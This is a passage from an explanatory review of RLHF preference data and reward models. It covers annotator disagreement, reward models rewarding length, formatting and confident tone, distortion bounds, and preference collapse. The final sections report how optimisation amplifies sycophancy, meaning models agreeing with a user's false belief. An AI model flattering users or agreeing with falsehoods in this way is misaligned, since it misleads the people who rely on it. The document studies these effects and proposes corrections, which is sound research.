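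Preference data are also limited because people can choose only among the answers they see, and language models write similar ones. In the same survey, all 21 models tested gave mostly secular, self-expressive answers in English, a range that covered 41% of the participants' preferences. A traditional answer appeared in only 15% of the sets of four answers sampled from one model in the usual way. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

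The researchers used four methods, including DPO, to try to steer two Llama models towards each set of values. Models fine-tuned with ordinary samples beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those fine-tuned with the deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A language model judged the comparisons, so the percentages don't measure human satisfaction. But the same judge scored both conditions, so the varied answers are the likely reason for the difference.

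The team used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts.

### What the labels reward

Even when annotators don't give reasons, researchers can look for features that the chosen answers share. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven public datasets without choosing the features in advance. They converted both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network then broke the difference down into 32 possible features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each one changed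 an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

Direct answers and visible structure won across datasets, but most other preferences varied:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
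| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Developers often mix preference datasets, which can combine conflicting preferences. HH-RLHF's annotators mostly wanted a model to refuse unethical requests, while LMArena's voters voted against refusals, including correct refusals of toxic requests. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF.

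These are correlations, and the sustainability result shows how they can mislead. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked, so the annotators were probably marking down irrelevant content. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of the environment, including in answers to questions about it.

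The annotators' written explanations provide a partial check on the method. In a sample of 5,000 Community Alignment pairs, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. So the method finds much of what annotators say they care about, but misses a good deal.

### Raters under strain

Raters differ from one another, but the same rater may also choose differently after a bad week. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that sustained stress or distressing material could shift what raters reward. This is plausible for workers who alternate between comparing answers and reviewing violent or abusive content.

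Suppose that rested raters choose a frank answer and a soothing one equally often, but raters under strain choose the soothing one 60% of the time. If half of the labels come from raters under strain, the soothing answer wins 55% of the time, however many labels the developer buys. A large sample would average out most of the effect of mood if mood only varied from person to person around a stable judgement, but here strain shifts many raters in the same direction. Shared working conditions also make raters' errors resemble each other, which reduces how much each additional label adds. If the correlation between any two raters is 0.1, 100 raters give no more precision than about nine independent ones. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem, because a shared shift can make them agree more.

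The paper proposes an audit, with five predictions, the effect sizes that would support them, and a plan for a pilot study. It has no measurements yet, so it doesn't show that strain changed anyone's preference labels or affected any existing model. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and public datasets rarely show how long a rater had been working or what she had read before. Vendors could test the idea more easily than outsiders because they have the work schedules.

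### When 60 people outvote 40

Suppose 100 people rate two answers, A and B, from 0 (useless) to 1 (ideal). Sixty rate A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and the other forty rate A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. If each person votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 60 to 40, even though B is more useful on average (0.66 versus 0.40).

But people don't always vote for the answer they slightly prefer, and this inconsistency lets the votes reflect some of how much they care. Suppose each person chooses A with a probability given by the logistic function of k times the difference between A's value and B's, where k measures how consistently people act on small differences. At k = 5, the sixty mild supporters of A choose it only 62% of the time, while the forty opponents choose it 2% of the time. A then gets 38% of the votes, and B rightly wins. At k = 20, the mild supporters choose A 88% of the time, A gets 53%,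 and the wrong answer wins again. If people chose perfectly consistently, the votes would carry no information about how much they care.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove how bad the result can get under these assumptions. They consider a finite set of possible answers to one prompt, and each user values each answer between 0 and 1. Users drawn at random from the population compare randomly drawn pairs of answers in the noisy way just described. The trained model may give any mixture of answers within a fixed KL distance of the reference model. "Distortion" is the highest average value any such model could provide, divided by the average value the trained model provides, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

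If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below k/2, even with infinitely many users. At k = 5 the exact limit is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get only 40% of the available value. This is because the logistic function is curved, so average values can't be recovered from average choices.

RLHF does worse than this limit. Without the constraint on distance from the reference model, its worst-case distortion is at least about k and at most on the order of k². With the constraint, it can grow exponentially in k, and if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, it has no bound. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting. Nash learning from human feedback stays at about k/2 in every case. It looks for a model whose answers do at least as well as those of any other permitted model in head-to-head votes, without first combining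 everyone's choices into one set of scores.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't claim that real users lose this much. Their definition also assumes that one person's 0.9 is comparable with another's and that developers should want a high average, which can still leave a minority badly served. But the proof shows that standard RLHF can fall well short of the best average however many people take part.

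### An old objection and four replies

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), an early review, objected that the field assumed human preferences to be stable, universal and objective. It covered 95 articles found up to February 2023. Many aimed for "high-quality" text without discussing whether people agreed on what that was. Almost all relied on crowdworkers, and in at least 13 the researchers did part of the work, such as writing example prompts or evaluating answers. Most comparison tasks didn't let an annotator reject both answers.

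Some datasets now record more. HelpSteer3-Preference lets annotators mark both answers as invalid, and PRISM and Community Alignment record who made each choice. But the more basic objection still applies whenever a developer merges everyone's labels into one score.

Better instructions are the least expensive way to make preference labels more consistent. In *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers studied a shared codebook and then independently identified the values expressed in 200 items from HH-RLHF. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance. But classifying text is easier to standardise than choosing a preferred answer. Clear instructions should reduce mistakes, and they can also tell annotators whether to prefer short answers to long ones. In that case, the labels record the developer's policy rather than the annotators' own tastes.

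Recording annotators' reasons helps developers find out what went wrong. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes its dataset as the first open general-purpose preference dataset with human-written justifications, and Community Alignment includes them for 44% of its comparisons. So far, there is better evidence that reasons help with auditing than that they improve training. An audit can lead to a repair even without recorded reasons. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46% of the safety questions in a standard test right, up from 9%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Here too the researchers overruled the voters, which is defensible for dangerous requests but much less so for matters of taste.

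Finer-grained labels preserve some of the intensity of preference that a vote discards. Kirk, Bean and colleagues cite two early studies in which numerical ratings proved more useful than pairwise comparisons. PRISM's sliders also record how large a difference is, but they take more effort to use, and one person's 80 may be another's 60. Developers can also keep every annotator's label and train the reward model to predict a range of scores instead of one number. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this, their model got better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, improving by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

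The most direct way to handle real disagreement is to train separate models, or at least separate scores, for different people. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points cut an answer's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Adjusting for this preference, with 16 conversations per person, improved predictions of that person's other choices by about one percentage point. The gain was small, but it came from a single harmless feature. The researchers avoided personalising political views because they feared creating echo chambers.

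If people are divided into five groups and each group needs as many labels as one shared model, labelling costs five times as much. The survey of 15,000 people also suggests that nationality would be a poor basis for the groups. Zhang and colleagues got strong results when they steered models towards particular values, but only after changing the answers that annotators chose between. Adding more annotators to a dataset of near-identical answers would not have produced those results.

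## What reward models learn from large preference datasets

Preference labels usually come without reasons, so a reward model can learn to give higher scores for anything that regularly distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones, including length, a confident tone or bold type.

### How a shortcut gets into the score

In a typical reward model, a language model turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them for Llama 7B). A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The score gap between two answers to the same prompt is a weighted sum of the differences between their lists. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, fitting those weights to preference pairs is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers, called features. A feature gets a weight if it helps predict which answer wins,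 whether or not it makes the answer better. Training usually also changes the language model that produces the lists, but the same principle applies.

Suppose a toy reward model has only two features, correctness and length, and that annotators comparing equally correct answers prefer one with 100 extra words 60% of the time. The fitted weight on length is then ln 1.5, or 0.41 per 100 words. A user asks for the capital of Australia. One answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The other adds 300 words that thank the user and repeat the answer. The padding adds 1.22 to the score, so the reward model predicts that 77% of annotators would choose the longer answer.

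Suppose also that correct answers beat wrong ones of equal length 75% of the time, so correctness adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to an answer's reward. A padded answer that wrongly names Sydney then outscores the short correct one once it is about 270 words longer.

A reward model can learn to favor long answers even if the annotators didn't like padding. Long answers often contain more information, and the annotators may have wanted the information. If length and information always went together in the training pairs, a reward model that relied entirely on length would fit the labels as well as one that relied on information. Only pairs in which the longer answer is not the more informative one, such as a short informative answer against a long empty one, can separate the two preferences.

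### Five reward models, tested for bias

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built such pairs to test five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one that led the main public benchmark at the time. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, was also near the top. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model based on a smaller language model, DeBERTa.

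To measure length bias, the researchers had a small Llama model write a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They then had it pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. To measure bias against hedging, they used four sets of questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

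Their proposed correction needs no retraining. They run the reward model on texts that differ in one feature, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and average the internal lists of numbers for each version. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of those lists. Before the final layer computes a score, they remove the part of the answer's list that lies along this direction:

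h_new = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the list, p is the direction scaled to length one, and p · h measures how far h extends along p. If the final layer is a plain weighted sum, this is the same as setting its weight along p to zero. But it also removes anything else the reward model represents along p.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model gained or lost when the correct answer was padded or hedged.

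| Reward model | Padded, before correction | Padded, after | Hedged, before correction | Hedged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. It did no better than guessing when the correct and incorrect solutions were of similar length, but picked the correct one 84% of the time when it was padded. The four newer models are biased towards short answers. Fein and colleagues think this is because developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and overcorrected. The small model that padded the solutions may also have introduced mistakes, which could justify part of the newer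 models' drop in accuracy.

The correction for hedging also showed that the Skywork Llama reward model's scores contained some information about its own reliability, which its bias against hedging had concealed. On MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, the model originally scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged one almost every time. After the correction, it did so on 65% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong.

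The same method worked less evenly on other biases. When the researchers moved the correct answer among four multiple-choice positions, DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics questions varied with a standard deviation of 28 points, which the correction cut to 4. The Skywork Llama model's standard deviation was about 8 before and after. The researchers also labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it got right. The correction raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork Qwen 8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama model, which did better with half the correction.

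Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. When the researchers added a user's wrong guess to questions that a reward model had answered correctly, the five models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Correcting for this also removed useful agreement. On BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, the Allen Institute's model preferred the user's wrong answer 55% of the time before the correction and 52% after it. But on questions the model would have got wrong alone, the share of cases where it preferred a user's correct answer fell from 78% to 20%. Good and bad agreement apparently lie along much the same direction, so a method that removes a direction can't separate them.

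The last bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues measured how probable each text was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The researchers call this contamination by style. The higher scores could also be partly deserved, since an answer that is probable under a fairly good language model may be better.

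In best-of-64 tests on new mathematics problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. With the newer models, accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less. Their lower scores for padded answers seem to do little harm in mathematics when the candidates are a model's ordinary answers, but we can't tell from tests with one right answer whether the same is true for essays or advice.

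### Fifteen million votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models just needed more data. The team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, used votes from public forums, which provided data on a scale that paid annotation rarely allows. They paired answers to the same question that had different net votes. For each of Quora, Reddit and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, they first trained a model on 800,000 pairs. StackExchange gave the best results on all five test collections, and training on its mathematics board alone worked nearly as well as training on the whole network. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs.

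The measure was the Bradley-Terry loss on new pairs, where lower is better. The results depended on the kind of test:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer reads well but contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily at every model size. It followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cuts the loss by about the same proportion.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics and code with checkable answers, the 72-billion model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on others, while the smallest didn't improve on any.
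- On subjective tests, where people or GPT-4 had chosen the answer they liked better, the loss soon levelled off or rose, whatever the model size.

Style explains part of the third result. Wang, Lin and colleagues measured how strongly length and formatting correlated with the choices of the reward models and the forum users. Early in training, the reward models depended on both features more than the forum users did. The models were right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. More training raised the second figure without lowering the first. Larger models and more data reduced the reliance on length, as one would expect if weak models had been using length as a substitute for qualities they couldn't recognise.

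This made the reward models look worse on some subjective tests, because the labels in those tests favoured long or heavily formatted answers. When Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted for style, the results changed substantially for LMArena's public votes and GPT-4's choices, but hardly at all for HelpSteer2, which used trained annotators. The adjustment also put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests. But additional data still didn't help, and the researchers don't settle why. One possibility is that annotators disagree about many of these pairs, in which case an overconfident reward model gets a worse loss.

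Training a reward model on forum votes first can also help it learn from a small set of paid labels. The researchers trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, with and without the forum stage. The forum stage raised accuracy from 83% to 90% on one adversarial test, but only from 65% to 67% on human choices from LMArena. The adversarial gain disappeared when they used 800,000 preference pairs instead of the 7,000.

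### Forty million pairs, and a third of them discarded

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and concluded that most of the benefit came from cleaning them. Human annotators first checked a small set of pairs. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt, and the team trained a reward model on these labels. The team next looked for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong, and labelled them. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs.

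The rest of the process was automatic. If the reward model's ranking of a pair matched the existing label, the pair could stay; otherwise, language models judged it again. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the data further. About 26 million pairs remained.

In an experiment on an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncleaned preference pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. But about 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier public one, which had 70 billion parameters. Many of the discarded labels apparently marked the worse response as the better one. When the team reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

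Human involvement helped mainly when it was careful. Filtering by people improved the starting reward model by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. This may not be a real improvement, because the sets of pairs used in the comparison already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators had written guidance for each pair, and to 3.2 when they could also check facts with search engines and language models.

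The cleaned data also greatly reduced the influence of style. RM-Bench, a test of subtle errors, has an easy version in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style and a hard version in which the wrong answer does. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B scored 92% on the easy version and 48% on the hard one, slightly worse than guessing. The Skywork Llama 8B model scored 97% and 87%. But the same Skywork model lost 27 points in Fein and colleagues' tests when a correct answer began with a hedge, so cleaning had left another shortcut in place.

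WorldPM and Skywork agree that adding more raw preference pairs doesn't help with subjective preferences, and Skywork cites WorldPM in support. They also agree that reward models can come to rely much less on style. They seem to disagree about whether uncleaned data helps in general, since WorldPM's 15 million forum votes improved adversarial and objective results, while Skywork's 12 million public pairs improved nothing.

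The experiments differ enough to explain this. Wang, Lin and colleagues used one forum, chosen for its quality, and trained ordinary language models that had never learned from preferences. The Skywork team mixed dozens of sources, many with labels from language models, and started from a reward model that had already learned from good pairs. They also reported an average over benchmarks, which can hide a gain on one kind of test. Their reward models had at most 8 billion parameters, a size at which WorldPM's objective results were mixed too. Together, the two experiments support the view that a large dataset helps if its labels contain information the reward model lacks, and size alone is a poor guide to whether they do.

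### How well a benchmark score predicts the trained model

All these comparisons rely on benchmarks, which are useful only if reward models that score well also produce good language models. High scores on *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark, no longer reliably indicate this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance in the language models trained with them.

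Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so guessing yields 25%. The prompts cover six areas:

- Factuality: avoiding answers with false statements.
- Precise instructions: obeying constraints such as "Answer without the letter u".
- Mathematics: recognising the correct solution.
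- Safety: refusing or complying where appropriate.
- Focus: staying on the subject of the question.
- Ties: treating equally good answers alike.

The prompts on ties help check whether reward models rely on shortcuts. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, without strongly preferring red over green. About 70% of the benchmark's prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on this benchmark than on its first version.

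Reward models' benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers that one Tülu 3 model gave to each question in seven standard tests. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87.

For reinforcement learning, benchmark scores are a much weaker guide. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 model with PPO using 17 different reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models also gave poor results. These were built on Meta's instruction-trained Llama, while the model being trained came from Tülu's supervised fine-tuning, although both descend from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on a different mix of prompts. The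 researchers therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

A high benchmark score doesn't rule out the biases described earlier either. When Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty for hedging, the average accuracy of their five reward models on *RewardBench 2* stayed at 70.1%. They reasonably present this as evidence that the correction does no harm, but it also means that a developer who looked only at the benchmark would hardly have noticed the penalty.

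### Preferences from before the labels

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible reply to a prompt. It then used word lists from psychology to identify the values expressed by the highest- and lowest-scoring words. Public reward models built on Llama differed systematically in these values from those built on Google's Gemma.

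The researchers traced the differences to the probabilities that the base models gave to words. They turned the differences in log probability between Llama and Gemma into scores, much as DPO does with a model and its reference model, and found the same pattern of values. To rule out that Llama and Gemma developers had used different preference labels, they trained their own reward models from both base models with the same source and amount of preference data, and the value differences reappeared.

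Other results show how much the starting model matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat much larger Llama-based ones in mathematics, whichever preference data they used. Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs, yet the Llama version scored 87% on the hard part of RM-Bench and the Qwen version 70%. These differences in skill don't prove anything about values, but they make it less surprising that traces of the starting model remain after training on millions of labels.

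### Errors that more data can and cannot remove

Random labeling mistakes matter less as the dataset grows, and so do errors caused by missing examples, provided the new pairs supply those examples. WorldPM's early reliance on length came largely from missing examples. The forum data contained enough short winning answers to correct it, but the reward models needed millions of pairs and enough parameters to learn from them. It is less clear whether more data corrects values inherited from the starting model. In principle, labels that bear directly on a value should outweigh the starting model's leaning, but few preference pairs test any particular value.

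Collecting more data does not remove a bias that is in the labels themselves. Suppose annotators like padding, and choose the answer with 100 extra words 60% of the time when nothing else differs. With 100 such pairs, the fitted weight on those extra words could easily be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. With 10,000 pairs, it will usually fall between 0.36 and 0.45. A reward model trained on the small dataset might miss the bias by luck, but one trained on the large dataset will reproduce it almost exactly.

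In WorldPM, too, voters' choices correlated with length. Some of that correlation is legitimate, because a longer answer to a technical question is often more complete. But a reward model that fit the votes perfectly would also learn any part that is only a taste for long answers. To remove that part, developers need different labels or a correction to the score, and they have to decide how much length should count. The newer reward models penalize padding, which suggests that developers can easily overcorrect.

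## How optimisation turns a small preference into a large bias

A reward model can match its annotators' preferences exactly and still lead to a language model with a much stronger bias. If annotators pick the padded answer 60% of the time, a well-fitted reward model predicts 60%, but a language model trained on its scores may pad nearly every answer. This can happen without any further error, because the solution to the last training step's objective multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential function of its score.

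### From a gap in scores to a change in odds

Take a trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as opening with a compliment on the question. Suppose the reward model adds the same amount, the gap, to the score of every answer with the trait, and that answers with and without it score equally well in all other respects. In the ideal solution, answers with the trait then get an extra factor of exp(gap/β), which changes the ratio between the two groups:

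new odds of the trait = old odds × exp(gap/β)

Suppose annotators prefer an answer that opens with a compliment 60% of the time when nothing else differs. The reward gap is then ln 1.5, and training multiplies the odds of a compliment by 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 0.2, that factor is about 7.6. If the reference model opens 20% of its answers with a compliment, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Training raises them to about 1.9, so 65% of answers now open with a compliment.

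The table shows where the same 60:40 tilt leads from other starting points.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Trait starts in 1% of answers | Trait starts in 20% | Trait starts in 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 27% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.2% | 36% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 7% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 37% | 94% | 98% |

The effect of these β values depends on the scale of the scores. If a reward model makes every gap between scores twice as large as it should be, the effect is the same as halving β. Practical algorithms also stop before they reach the ideal solution, so the table shows the result that training moves towards, and a short run may get only part of the way there.

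The same arithmetic makes RLHF useful. If annotators prefer correct answers to wrong ones 75% of the time, the reward gap is ln 3, and optimising with β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 243. A model that starts out right 20% of the time would end up right 98% of the time, making it far more reliable than its annotators. Developers want this sharpening for accuracy, but they also get it for compliments, because the formula amplifies every reward gap in the same way.

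### Why the model doesn't match its annotators

If the starting model gives two answers equally often and β is 0.2, a 60:40 split among annotators becomes a split of about 88:12 in the trained model's answers. On a question of taste or politics, this poorly reflects what people wanted, since 40% of them preferred an answer that the model now gives about 12% of the time.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model reproduces the annotators' split only if β equals 1 and the reference model gives every valid answer the same probability, which no real language model does. Suppose annotators prefer apples to oranges 70:30, and the reference model already says apples 80% of the time. Even with β = 1, training multiplies the reference model's odds of 4 by the annotators' odds of 7/3. The new odds are about 9.3,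 so the trained model says apples 90% of the time. The reward model in this example is perfect, so better labels wouldn't help.

Tuning β doesn't solve the problem either, because developers normally choose a single β for all prompts, and the right value differs from question to question. Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B 60:40, but the reference model gives A only 10% of the time and B the rest. The trained model gives A 14% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 0.1. A β of about 0.16 would produce the desired 60%. If the reference model gave both answers equally often, the right value would be 1.

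Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority view practically disappears. Without a KL penalty, if 51% of annotators prefer one answer, the best-scoring model gives that answer every time. With a penalty, collapse in this strict sense comes from the reference model. If the reference model gives A 99% of the time and β is 1, the trained model still gives A 98.5% of the time, even though 60% of annotators prefer B. The 88:12 result is milder and has a different cause, since the starting model was balanced and the small β amplified the annotators' preference.

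To see how lopsided real starting models are, the researchers drew two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. In most pairs, one answer was overwhelmingly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that the gap comes from differences in length. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one half, 50 more tokens make an answer about 10¹⁵ times less likely. The result is therefore weaker evidence that opinions vanish. It compares two exact wordings, and a model can still express a minority opinion often by spreading it over thousands of wordings, each of them improbable.

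Their fix replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so the developer maximises E[r(x, y) − ln π(y | x)]. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r) and no longer depends on the reference model, so a 60:40 split stays 60:40. But the reference model also keeps a language model from writing nonsense, which the reward model never learned to score. The researchers therefore apply the new term only to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model and keep the old penalty for the rest. The remaining mismatch between the trained model and the reward model, measured as a KL divergence where zero is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

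The repair left most of the mismatch in place. As a side effect, the version with the closest match in one set of runs wrote answers about twice as long as those from ordinary RLHF. Matching the split among annotators is also the wrong goal for many questions. If 40% of annotators believe a false claim, a model should not repeat it 40% of the time. A developer would have to separate questions of taste from questions of fact before choosing a penalty.

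### A trait only has to accompany high scores

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so a fixed gap is a convenient assumption. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a result that doesn't need it. They were interested in models that agree with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any trait that can be expressed as a number. They define β as the inverse of the β used here, so a larger value in their formulas means stronger optimisation. In the present notation, with t(y) as the amount of the trait in answer y, the theorem is

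E_new[t] − E_ref[t] = Cov_ref(t, exp(r/β)) / E_ref[exp(r/β)]

The left side is the change in the average amount of the trait on a given prompt. Cov is the covariance between the trait and the exponential of the score, taken over the reference model's answers. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Training therefore strengthens a trait exactly when the reference model's answers with more of it tend to have larger exponentiated scores.

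For a yes/no trait, this becomes a more general version of the odds formula:

new odds = old odds × m₁/m₀

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers that have the trait, and m₀ is the average over those that lack it. When the gap is fixed, m₁/m₀ equals exp(gap/β).

The theorem holds regardless of why the trait and the scores go together. A reward model may give higher scores to agreement itself, or to confident prose, and the agreeing answers may happen to be more confident. Agreement becomes more common either way. Secure knowledge in the starting model gives some protection. If the model almost always corrects a particular mistake, its odds of agreeing with that mistake are close to zero, and multiplying them changes little.

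Stronger optimisation can reverse the effect of weaker optimisation, because averages of exponentials depend heavily on the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while a tenth of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher mean score, 1 against 0.3. Starting from 50%, weak optimisation with β = 2 raises the share of agreeing answers to 55%, but stronger optimisation with β = 0.5 lowers it to 15%. A few extremely persuasive agreeing answers could cause the opposite reversal, so a developer can't safely extrapolate from a mild training run to a strong one.

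Shapira and colleagues also prove a similar rule for best-of-N. It weights each answer by U to the power N − 1, where U is the proportion of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Best-of-N can only choose among the N answers it draws, so the trait's new share can't exceed the chance that at least one of them has it, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have. For a trait in 1% of starting answers, that chance is about 15% with N = 16.

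The reward's tilt for or against agreement comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the reward model fits the annotators' choices perfectly, the tilt depends on the average log odds that the agreeing answer wins, which can favour a different side from a simple count of wins. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. They win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average score is lower than that of the correcting answers, because a near-certain loss moves the scores much further than a narrow win.

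The researchers also conjecture that annotators who write a prompt and then judge the answers, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 2, will reward agreement more often, because they may hold the false belief that the prompt expresses. Nobody has tested this yet, though a vendor could do so cheaply by having other annotators judge the answers to half of the prompts.

### Sixty-four answers on each side

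To find out how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct any mistake. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

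On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score, and the proportion was similar for all the reward models. Some of this may reflect style, because an instruction to support the user can produce warmer and more assertive prose, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. This is a serious possibility, since other public reward models penalise hedging heavily. The reward models tested were also older and smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

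They next applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3. As N grew, the share of agreeing answers rose on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and fell on the others. This is not very surprising, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the test does show that a tilt measured on specially instructed answers carries over to another model's ordinary ones. The Llama model also became more sycophantic after further training with PPO.

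The correction they propose subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if agreement would not have grown

With a fixed gap, λ equals the gap. The researchers prove that the corrected model agrees no more often than the reference model and that it is closer, in KL divergence, to the uncorrected trained model than any other model with this property. They didn't train a model with this correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar but cruder penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. It isn't known whether the more precise penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF.

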